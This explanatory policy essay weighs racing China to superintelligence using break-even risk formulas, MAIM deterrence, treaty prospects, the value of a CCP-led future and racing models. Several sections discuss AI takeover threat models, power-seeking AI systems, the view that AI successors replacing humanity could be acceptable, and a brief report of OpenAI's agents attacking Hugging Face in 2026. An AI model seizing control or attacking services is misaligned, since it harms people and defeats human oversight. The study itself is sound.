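Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and that they saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people connected with the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which stood to gain from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum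 made a similar argument in 2025. They wrote that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their models.

Some of these signs have weakened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. It also said that the Chinese government had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the army was using commercial AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%. This evidence shows that China wants to be strong in AI and could join a race quickly, but not that its government is trying to build superintelligence first.

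China also has a serious shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic uses this to argue that the United States can secure a long lead if it acts soon. But if China is that far behind, the United States also has time to be more careful. American models were probably at least several months ahead in May 2026, though Anthropic says such estimates are uncertain.

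Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the company expects a continuing contest. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the argument for taking a large risk. If there is no finish line, falling behind in 2028 need not mean that China controls the future, so l is lower than in Aschenbrenner's account.

If China is not racing, an American race might lead it to start. In that case, whether a government should hold back depends on how it ranks the four possible results. The table shows three sets of illustrative payoffs for one country, where higher numbers are better.

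| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after their criticisms | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier example of two evenly matched powers, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the second row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing because of its dangers and because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A government that is unsure what its rival will do still does slightly better by racing, since it gets 1 rather than 0 if the rival races and loses nothing by racing if the rival holds back. Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that a government can make its rival less likely to race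 by holding back itself. They do not say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does.

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear. With their numbers, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back too. That threshold seems easy to meet, but it depends on the payoff when both hold back, which they set at 10. If the payoff were 3, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back.

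Aschenbrenner would give racing alone (the third row) a much higher number than 2, because he thinks a lone American lead is probably the safest path. The disagreement is mostly about what an unopposed American project would lead to.

### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks supporters of racing what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China, and China's leaders responded by declaring an emergency and starting their own crash programme. The United States could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking, or seek approval for air strikes on it. It could share its AI with China. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China caught up, but then it is hard to see what racing would have achieved.

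Gwern suspects that governments would choose the easiest option, not the one the advocates have in mind. The United States did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Von Neumann's plan to attack at once might have preserved the monopoly, Gwern writes, but "that plan was never going to happen".

Aschenbrenner's answer is that the United States would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and agree not to develop dangerous AI of its own. China would have good reason to accept, because it would know that it had lost. He compares this with the system for limiting nuclear weapons, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear energy if they gave up the bomb.

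Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting a deal or disarm it with acceptable losses. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first. China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, despite being able to do so at any time. An offer made earlier, before either side was winning, might be easier to trust because both sides could still enforce it.

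If the deal failed, the United States might have to choose between using its power and losing it. The value of winning (w in the formula) therefore depends on what a future president would decide in a crisis, which supporters of racing can only guess.

A system that gives the United States a decisive advantage over China also gives the people who control it a decisive advantage over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this would make a successful coup far more likely. A race would increase this risk because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to supervise it. In the 2026 essay that Axios quotes, Amodei also names AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and admits that this is awkward for him to say.

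Most supporters of racing treat an American victory as a victory for democracy. If that victory had a 20% chance of leading to a dictatorship at home no better than the rival's, w could be at most 0.8 even if the United States were certain to win. The formula should include this risk because the argument is about preventing permanent tyranny, whether foreign or American.

### Agreeing not to build it

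An agreement between the two countries could avoid most of these dangers. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful", mainly because cheating would be too tempting. The arms treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, a country could win the race with one secret project. A government that understood this would fear that the other side was cheating, and might cheat first.

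Katzke and Futerman describe research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspectors either see too little to detect cheating or so much that they learn military secrets. The hardest technologies to control are those that have similar civilian and military versions and are used throughout the economy. AI in general is like this, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all of it to succeed.

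They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence. Building it with present methods would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see. No economy yet depends on superintelligence, so governments could ban it without giving up anything they already use. Inspectors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices in the chips could provide further checks. They argue that the checks would not have to be perfect, because a country in a trust dilemma wants to cheat only if it expects the other to.

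This works only if governments see the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do. A government that thinks it can build superintelligence safely is back in the first row of the table and will cheat when it can. The checks may also weaken over time. If better algorithms let people build superintelligence with ordinary computers, or across many small sites, satellites will no longer be enough.

Some supporters of a ban would enforce it by war if necessary. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

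Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty are reasonable, but his own plan ends with one, a nonproliferation deal. It would also need inspectors, and better algorithms would pose the same problem. The main difference is that the United States would be strong enough to enforce it alone.

### Sabotage instead of a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes another way to stop a rival, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, no country would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to wreck any project that came close. The rivals might begin with secret sabotage, then use open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

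Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that this might appeal to governments because disabling a rival's project could cost much less than trying to outrun it. It would keep the rival from dominating without the government having to build a dangerous system itself. The delay would also give researchers time to work on safety. In the formula, MAIM is meant to lower l without the AI risk that a race adds to p.

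But MAIM replaces that risk with a risk of war. Suppose it carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, and one such war in ten left no survivors. The resulting 1% risk of extinction would be far below the 20% risk in the hurried-project example. As in the 1962 case, this comparison leaves out the deaths in a war that humanity survived.

MAIM could fail in several ways. A well-protected project might withstand sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. The threat also works only if both sides believe in it. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated might ignore the warning and provoke a war that nobody wanted. Finally, no clear line separates ordinary AI research from a bid for superintelligence, whereas everyone can tell whether a nuclear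 weapon has exploded.

The arrangement would also weaken over time. Sabotaging large data centres would not stop people from inventing better chips and algorithms, so a rival might eventually not need large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development but probably not halt it. They also worry that each country would train its best AI systems to work against its rivals, which might encourage the systems to seek power.

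MAIM resembles Russell's ultimatum, and Lackey's criticism also applies to it, since the threat must be either a bluff or a real commitment to attack. But MAIM has a mild first step that Russell's threat lacked, because a country can sabotage a computer system without killing anyone. MAIM's demand is also less one-sided than Russell's, because the United States would have to accept the same limit on its own projects.

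Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether MAIM or a race would be more likely to cause nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves further study, especially as an emergency measure if an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed imminent.

### Policy in late 2026

The Trump administration talks as though the United States were in a race, but it has several times loosened the export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not fully committed to racing. Loosening the controls is also hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's fears or Anthropic's advice, since he and the company both regard the American lead in computing power as vital. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from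 getting round the controls by using American chips remotely, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

Calls to slow AI development had become prominent by September 2026. President Trump played them down, saying that the country needed only a smart president to keep AI under control. Critics of regulation, including his administration, cite the danger of falling behind competitors. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August that it was important to take "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

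China's stated priorities do not include racing to superintelligence. According to Anthropic, China's "AI+" programme aims to spread AI through the economy and the government, and the country gives high priority to robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Pursuing these aims could still make China more powerful, and the investments would help it if it later decided to race. Rendall and colleagues cite reports that China plans to lead the world in regulating AI, but also that people there have begun to talk about superintelligence.

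Critics and supporters of an American lead both favour talking with China about AI safety. Neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without permission. They recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety.

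Anthropic supports such discussions too, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Rendall and colleagues worry that trying to get far ahead might start the race. Sharing safety methods need not wait for this disagreement to be settled, because a method that helps China keep control of its AI would lower the risk to everyone, whichever country leads. The exception is a method that also makes AI more capable, because a government trying to protect its lead would be reluctant to share it.

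## How bad would a future under the Chinese Communist Party be?

Most arguments for racing China assume that a future led by the Communist Party would be much worse than one led by the United States. The break-even risk depends heavily on how much worse, but few people have tried to estimate this. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is one attempt. OscarD, who works on international AI governance and is not American, wanted to check whether he favoured the United States only because he had more friends there.

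### Good lives and lost potential

OscarD expects that people would live fairly well if the party had a superintelligence that obeyed it. He considers three common complaints about Chinese rule and finds each less decisive over the long term than it looks today.

The first is the persecution of minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs. He thinks this would have little effect on the total value of the future, because the vast majority of future people, including digital ones, would probably be culturally Han Chinese. He says this could be partly because the party had brutally assimilated everyone else. This calculation is uncomfortable, since the future looks better partly because the victims are no longer there to be counted.

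He suggests that the party polices speech because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that superintelligence had made rebellion impossible, the party might tolerate protests and use tiny drones to stop only serious violence. He admits that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when they were secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He also thinks a superintelligence might process enough information to make central planning competitive with markets, and would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

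OscarD still thinks that most of the possible value would be lost. Over the past few centuries people have come to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and his impression is that most of this progress began in the West. He thinks the best futures might depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. A society with many competing views would be more likely to find them than a few leaders with permanent power, who would have little reason to look. An excellent future could then be astronomically better than a pretty good one. He blames the party's system of government rather than Chinese values, because Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal.

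### What the commenters disputed

A commenter called titotal objected that OscarD treats the party's present values as fixed, although its leaders' worldview has changed massively several times in a century. Caplan, writing at Econlib, gives the example of Deng Xiaoping, who let people resume relatively normal lives after Mao's death and began moving towards a market economy. OscarD replied that superintelligence could stop this kind of change. If so, the date of the lock-in matters a great deal, because a party that fixed its values in 1970 would have kept Mao's, while one that did so in 1985 would have kept Deng's.

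Others questioned how much OscarD knew about Chinese thought. One asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, and he replied that his claim was based on impressions and that he found Western analytic philosophy more useful. Joseph Chu pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their consequences and emphasised human equality, much as utilitarians later did. Kevin Xia suggested that a pragmatic Chinese government might replace factory farming with alternative proteins sooner than the United States, where the subject could become politically charged. OscarD found this plausible. An earlier switch would matter a lot to anyone who thinks the future will contain vast numbers of animals.

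Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the comparison should focus on the leaders. If power will be concentrated anyway, a country's liberal traditions matter less than whether the few people in charge would try to become wiser before making permanent decisions. OscarD's post doesn't answer this question for either country.

By the end of the discussion, OscarD was still fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values, but "quite uncertain how large this effect is". So he was fairly confident that r is below 1 but unsure how far below, and the size of the justified risk depends on how far below 1 it is.

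### Would American control be any better?

The relative value r rises if the American future is worse than its supporters expect. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 question on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, asks what life would be like under each government for someone who is not its citizen. The question is fair, since most people are citizens of neither country. One reply compared American talk of a Manhattan Project for AI to a call for global domination.

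Wei Dai, commenting on OscarD's post, thought the Western model of government might not survive AGI, wherever it was built. He expected the economy to run on copies of a single AI, or on AIs that shared its values, because this would waste less effort on conflicting aims. The variety of values that OscarD hopes for would then disappear in the West too. Wei Dai also feared the opposite possibility, that Western subcultures would break away with vast computing power and live by their own rules. He was torn, and said he might slightly prefer a Chinese-led future.

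Chu worried that the heads of American AI companies might end up owning nearly everything, while everyone else lived on an income that the owners could withdraw. A party that is at least nominally communist might share the wealth more evenly, though it might also keep the benefits for itself. OscarD replied that a state may stop looking after people once it no longer needs their work, unless they keep some political power. This is a good argument for democracy, but it is a reason to prefer the American side only if Americans keep that power.

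Democracies have a much better historical record than totalitarian regimes. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues attribute about 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. They are unsure about many of their classifications, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

However, a government can help others kill people without killing anyone itself. In the comments on the report, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist described the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement and intelligence support. One co-author agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but argued that liberal states commit such crimes by violating their own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections help them recognise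 what they have done. In this case the correction came far too late for the victims. Safeguards also work only while people outside the government can put pressure on it, and a leader with an obedient AI workforce would have less need to listen to them.

A calculation should count this danger only once. If w already includes the chance that an American victory leads to a dictatorship, r should compare the Chinese future with an American future that stays free.

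### The ethical view sets the number

Two people who expect exactly the same Chinese-led future can still disagree about r, because they value different things.

A person who counts only welfare might begin with how satisfied people are today. Arepo, another commenter on OscarD's post, looked up the World Happiness Report, which gave China a score of about 5.9 and Taiwan about 6.7, a ratio of 0.89. Because r measures value above extinction, this puts r close to 0.9 only if a score of 0 means a life exactly as good as no life. If only lives above 4 are worth living, the ratio is 0.72, and if the threshold is 5, it is 0.55. Some of the gap also comes from Taiwan being richer, a difference that AI might remove. Chu mentioned a 2023 Ipsos survey in which China came first in the world, but he gave it less weight after another commenter explained that Ipsos had surveyed people only online and so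 missed much of the poorer half of the population.

Someone who values freedom in itself will usually give a lower number, however content the citizens are. OscarD acknowledges that his relatively optimistic picture depends on leaving this value out. Jaspers thought life under total rule was hardly a human life, and a person who agreed might put r at 0.1 or lower. But Jaspers was describing regimes that controlled nearly everything. If the party restricted only politics and left people's private lives alone, even someone who cared deeply about freedom could reasonably choose 0.5.

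Someone who thinks the best futures are vastly better than good ones will care mostly about the chance of reaching them. Suppose a comfortable but unremarkable future is worth 1% of the best feasible one. Suppose also that an American-led world has a 10% chance of reaching the best future, a Chinese-led world has a 1% chance, and either is comfortable otherwise. The American-led future is then worth about 0.11 on average and the Chinese-led one about 0.02, so r is about 0.18, although nearly everyone in both worlds would probably be equally happy. If the Chinese-led world's chance were 5%, r would be about 0.55. OscarD holds a view of this kind, but he doesn't estimate the two chances, and it is hard to see what evidence he could use.

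The table shows what these differences imply for the break-even risk. As in the first section, q is 5%, and the last column is based on a 50% chance that the rival would gain lasting control without action and an 80% chance that action would prevent it.

| Relative value of a Chinese-led future (r) | A view that might lead to it | Break-even risk with no doubts | Break-even risk with both doubts |
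|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Welfare is what counts, and people would live nearly as well | 14.5% | about 8% |
| 0.5 | Freedom matters a lot, but private life would survive | 52.5% | about 21% |
| 0.1 | Life without freedom is worth little, or the best futures would be almost out of reach | 90.5% | about 36% |

A hurried project with a 20% chance of killing everyone fails both tests at r = 0.9 and passes both at the lower values, though barely at r = 0.5 with both doubts. Even a government that knew everything about the party's plans could therefore be unsure whether to accept the risk, because its citizens disagree about what makes a future good.

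Averaging their answers is not entirely neutral. If a third of the citizens hold each view, the average r is 0.5. But those who believe in vastly better futures also think that far more is at stake than the others do. If the government accepts their estimate of the stakes, their r will dominate the average, but if it gives every view the same scale, it rejects part of what they believe.

OscarD also expects a Chinese lead to make an AI takeover more likely, because fewer people in China have studied the danger and the race would probably be close. Chu replied that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had met a member of China's Politburo who took the danger very seriously. The party is preoccupied with keeping power, so it has reason to fear an AI that could take that power away. This disagreement is about q, so it should not change r.

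### Futures worse than extinction

The lowest value in the table is 0.1, but a permanent tyranny could have negative value. Toby Ord calls a permanent tyranny that some people impose on everyone else an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", and 80,000 Hours says that such a tyranny could be as bad as extinction or worse.

Soviet and Chinese rule both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. The history in Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, is therefore weak evidence that lasting communist rule would have a negative value. If a permanent regime followed the same pattern, most of its history would resemble the calmer periods. But the pattern depended on the dictators dying, and Althaus and colleagues suggest that radical life extension, or a digital copy of a ruler's brain, might let one dictator rule indefinitely.

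They are most worried about rulers who want others to suffer. Ordinary repression stops being useful once a regime is secure, but a ruler who thinks the wicked deserve eternal torment has a reason to inflict it for as long as possible. Superintelligence might let such a ruler do this on an enormous scale.

In a comment on OscarD's post, Wei Dai said that belief in eternal divine punishment is proportionately more common in the West. David Althaus replied in February 2026 with survey figures from his report that suggest the opposite. He and his colleagues counted people as endorsing eternal punishment only if they agreed that we should create hell to punish evil people if it did not exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan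 met all three conditions, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These results come from 1,084 of the 2,980 people in the original sample. The researchers removed participants who failed two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible birth year, or gave answers that were badly inconsistent when added up. The filtering greatly changed some results. In the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain, compared with at least 10% after filtering.

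This made Wei Dai suspect that the Chinese participants had answered less carefully, and that some careless answers remained after filtering. Clare Harris, one of the report's co-authors, replied that people clicking at random would rarely give all three answers, and that removing the attention checks hardly changed the main result. A rough calculation supports her first point. "Forever" was one of eleven options, so even if half of the random clickers agreed about creating hell and all of them chose at least 1%, fewer than 5% would meet the definition. But "forever" was the last option, so people who always choose the most extreme answer could still have inflated the figures.

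The samples were also small. If the participants were evenly divided among the six countries, there were about 180 in each, and the margin of error on a figure of 19% would be about six percentage points either way. The real gap between China and the United States could therefore be much smaller than the survey found. An online survey in China may also miss many poorer and rural people, as the Ipsos one did.

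We would learn little from even a perfect survey of the public about the people who would control a Chinese superintelligence. The party does not need to follow public opinion, and people who endorse eternal torment in a questionnaire might be unwilling to inflict it. It may be more useful to know that a sizeable minority gave these answers in every country named, including the United States and Britain.

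A small chance of a terrible future can greatly lower r. Suppose a normal Chinese-led future is worth 0.8, but there is a 5% chance of one filled with deliberate suffering, worth −10. The average falls to 0.26. If an American-led future carries no such danger, r is 0.26 and the simple break-even risk is about 75%. If it carries the same 5% danger, it is worth 0.45 on average, so r is 0.58 and the break-even risk falls to about 45%. If the danger is 10% on both sides, both futures are on average worse than extinction, so the calculation sets no limit on the risk.

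Anyone who would prefer human extinction to Chinese rule because of such dangers should therefore look just as hard for them under American leadership. Elias Au-Yeung, another of OscarD's commenters, thought an American-led future was less predictable than a Chinese-led one, so the worst outcomes might be more likely in it.

The calculation can also encourage the attitude it is meant to guard against. A reader of the report on fanaticism pointed out that if the future is almost infinitely valuable, a dogmatic person can use it to justify any means now. The reply agreed that this was a real concern. A government that was certain its rival would create hell would accept almost any risk of extinction to stop it, even if the rival had no such plan.

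### A human takeover or an AI takeover?

So far we have assumed that a failed gamble means extinction, which we assign a value of 0. But if a government loses control of a superintelligence, the AI may survive and shape the future. It is not obvious whether this would be worse than rule by a human rival.

Davidson (2025) suggests in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human who used AI to seize the world might be worse than an AI that seized it alone. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He calls the piece a rough research note. In Forethought's newsletter, he adds that future systems will have much more training in economically useful work, which could make them less nice. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is some evidence for this worry.

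The LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* includes another complication. An AI that takes over the world is unlikely to be typical, because a kind and honest one would probably not do so. The same is true of humans, but human values vary less, so a human who seizes power may still want many of the things other people want. We know much less about what an AI might want. Even if the average AI is better than the average human, the AIs that take over could be worse than the humans who do. A commenter in the same discussion said several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, and pointed out that Davidson wrote only "might" in the title.

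Davidson's comparison with a randomly chosen human also does not fit the Chinese case very well. Communist Party leaders rose through a political system that rewards ambition and ruthlessness, which should make them worse than average. But they already hold power, so they need not be the kind of people who would stage a coup. They also care about their families and country, while an AI might not care about anyone. Althaus and colleagues nevertheless think the very worst futures may come from a fanatic with a perfectly obedient AI. A vengeful ruler would have a reason to make people suffer, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to do so.

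### AI successors

Matthew Barnett, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that people exaggerate what would be lost in an AI takeover. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that killed or replaced everyone might still build one across the galaxy, and it might contain an enormous amount of value. He argues that an impartial utilitarian should not care whether the minds in it are human. He thinks people who treat an AI takeover as the end of all value usually rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

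Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy for the eight billion people who would die, but he denies that it would also destroy everything valuable in the future. He compares the replacement of humans by AIs to the way each generation dies and leaves the world to the next. The comparison leaves out a lot, because parents usually raise their successors and hope they will take over, whereas the AIs in this scenario might kill their predecessors.

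Readers objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. He replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be better or worse, so we should suspend judgement. But the uncertainty isn't quite symmetrical, because we know that humans are conscious and can live happy lives, and we don't know either about the AIs. And if value depends on a combination of things that few possible minds would choose to create, not knowing what an AI wants is a reason to expect it to create little value.

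Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they care about all minds, including ones that run on computer chips, and hope humanity will one day build minds greater than its own. But they expect that a superintelligence built in a rush would leave the galaxy empty and lifeless. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing creatures, because most possible goals leave no room for anyone else's.

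In a parable by Soares, an AI builds galaxies full of elaborate puppet shows with nobody to watch them, and burns up young alien civilisations along the way. Those civilisations matter to the calculation because an AI that destroyed other life would make the universe worse than human extinction alone would, even if the AI felt nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a future locked for ever into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian", which would apply to an American lock-in as well as a Chinese one. They do not want humans to keep control in all circumstances, but they want people to stop building superintelligence for the foreseeable future, until humanity understands far better how to create superintelligent minds that would use their power well.

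The value of an AI-run future can replace the 0 in the formula. Call it a, on the same scale as r, and let p and q now be the chances of an AI takeover with and without action. If action is certain to stop the rival, and the rival is otherwise certain to win, acting is worth (1 − p) + pa, and not acting is worth (1 − q)r + qa. Setting these equal gives a break-even risk of

[1 − (1 − q)r − qa] / (1 − a).

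With q at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Value of an AI-run future (a) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than extinction) | about 11% | about 37% | 62% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 14.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| 0.3 (some value survives) | about 19% | about 73% | any risk, even certainty |

If Barnett is right that AI successors could carry on much of what matters, a government can accept a much larger risk of losing control of AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a is about 0 or lower, and treating an AI takeover as equivalent to extinction was accurate or too optimistic. If a is higher than r, the government should prefer an AI takeover to a rival victory, so the formula sets no limit on the risk. Davidson's suggestion would have this effect if it applied to the Chinese leadership.

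That would be a bad reason to race. His argument applies equally to a small group of Americans who used AI to take over, and a race makes such a takeover more likely. The formula also leaves out the deaths of everyone now alive. Barnett cares a great deal about those people, and they would have little reason to take comfort in the quality of the civilisation that replaced them.

### Sharing control

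These calculations all assume that one side gets everything. If the two governments could agree to share the future, each would lose less by finishing second and would have less reason to accept a large risk.

Suppose that each side thinks its rival's future would be worth half as much as its own, and that value is proportional to the resources each controls. With q at 5%, the break-even risk is 52.5%. If both sides bind themselves to give the loser 20% of the world's future resources, winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.6, and the break-even risk falls to about 37%. If they agree to an equal split, winning and losing are each worth 0.75. Neither side gains anything by winning, so no extra risk is justified.

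Both sides might do better than the 0.75 each would get from an equal split if they want different things. The Chinese leadership may care most about governing China and keeping it secure, while people like OscarD care most about what happens across the rest of the universe over billions of years. Each side could give up what matters less to it in return for what matters more, which philosophers call moral trade. Each could then end up with a future worth, for example, 0.9 by its own standards. Another of OscarD's commenters thought that even a single victorious ruler might be generous, because the ruler would hardly miss a small part of such immense wealth, though he called this a hope rather than a solution.

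A world with several powers may also be more likely than one with a single winner. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, that gives a 74% chance of several powers after transformative AI arrives. They do not find this entirely reassuring, since a regime that wanted to create suffering could do so on an astronomical scale with 1% of the universe. If the rival's use of resources is ten times as bad as one's own use is good, giving it a tenth of them cancels the value of the rest. An agreement with such a rival would have to forbid certain uses of power everywhere, such as torturing digital minds. But fanatics tend to see any compromise as betrayal, so the rivals whose victory would be worst are also the least likely to accept these terms.

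The Chinese government has often bargained with its rivals, so it does not look like this kind of opponent. The harder problem may be that two governments could make an agreement that gives nothing to the people they rule. Someone who judges the future by welfare could be satisfied if China's share of it was prosperous. But an equal split might still leave half of humanity without freedom. For someone who values freedom, r would rise much more if the agreement also guaranteed everyone the right to leave.

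## Three attempts to calculate the AI gamble

The break-even formula takes the risk of extinction as given. In a race, however, each side affects that risk by choosing how careful to be, based partly on what it guesses the other side will do. Three attempts to calculate the AI gamble take some account of this: a 2013 model of competing laboratories, a 2024 simulation of an American race against China, and a 2026 model of two governments deciding whether to pause. Most of their inputs are guesses, so how easily the answers change matters as much as the answers themselves.

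### Enmity and the pressure to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so if a team with a safety level of 0.7 wins, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

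Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. If the disaster is extinction, this is the same scale as before, and r = 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0.2 values a rival's success at 0.8, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as extinction. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would make r negative.

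To measure how much skill matters compared with haste, they suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose the safety level s, each has an even chance of winning. One of them now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, d. This raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because either team's AI would succeed with probability s and the rival's success is worth e less. The gain is therefore d × s × e/µ. The cost is an extra risk of d in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or d/2. Both teams keep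 cutting their safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

s = µ/(2e).

If µ/(2e) is more than 1, both teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(2e). The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When µ and enmity are both 1, the equilibrium safety level is 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose total safety. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the risk of disaster falls to zero.

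In the break-even formula, a government's low opinion of its rival (a low r) only raises the risk it may accept. Here, when both sides think badly of each other, they also create a larger risk, and each is exposed to the other's recklessness as well as its own.

The danger is greater when the teams know more. Suppose both capabilities are public and the stronger team leads by 0.1. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of s, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.1. The weaker team would do this whenever s × e is greater than 0.1, because winning would then be worth more to it than the lost safety. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.1/e. With an enmity of 0.5, that is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.4, it could keep a safety level of 0.8.

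The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| Relative value of the rival's future (r) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case in which people would be safer knowing less. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking risks, and a team that knows the race is close can win by cutting safety slightly. The exact percentages deserve little trust, because when each team knows only its own capability, the formula still gives a risk of about one in three even if the teams hardly care who wins. That seems much too high for teams that could take their time.

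Adding teams usually increases the risk. If r is 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. The risk can fall, however, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5, it falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. The United States and China each have several companies building advanced AI, so five teams may be more realistic than two.

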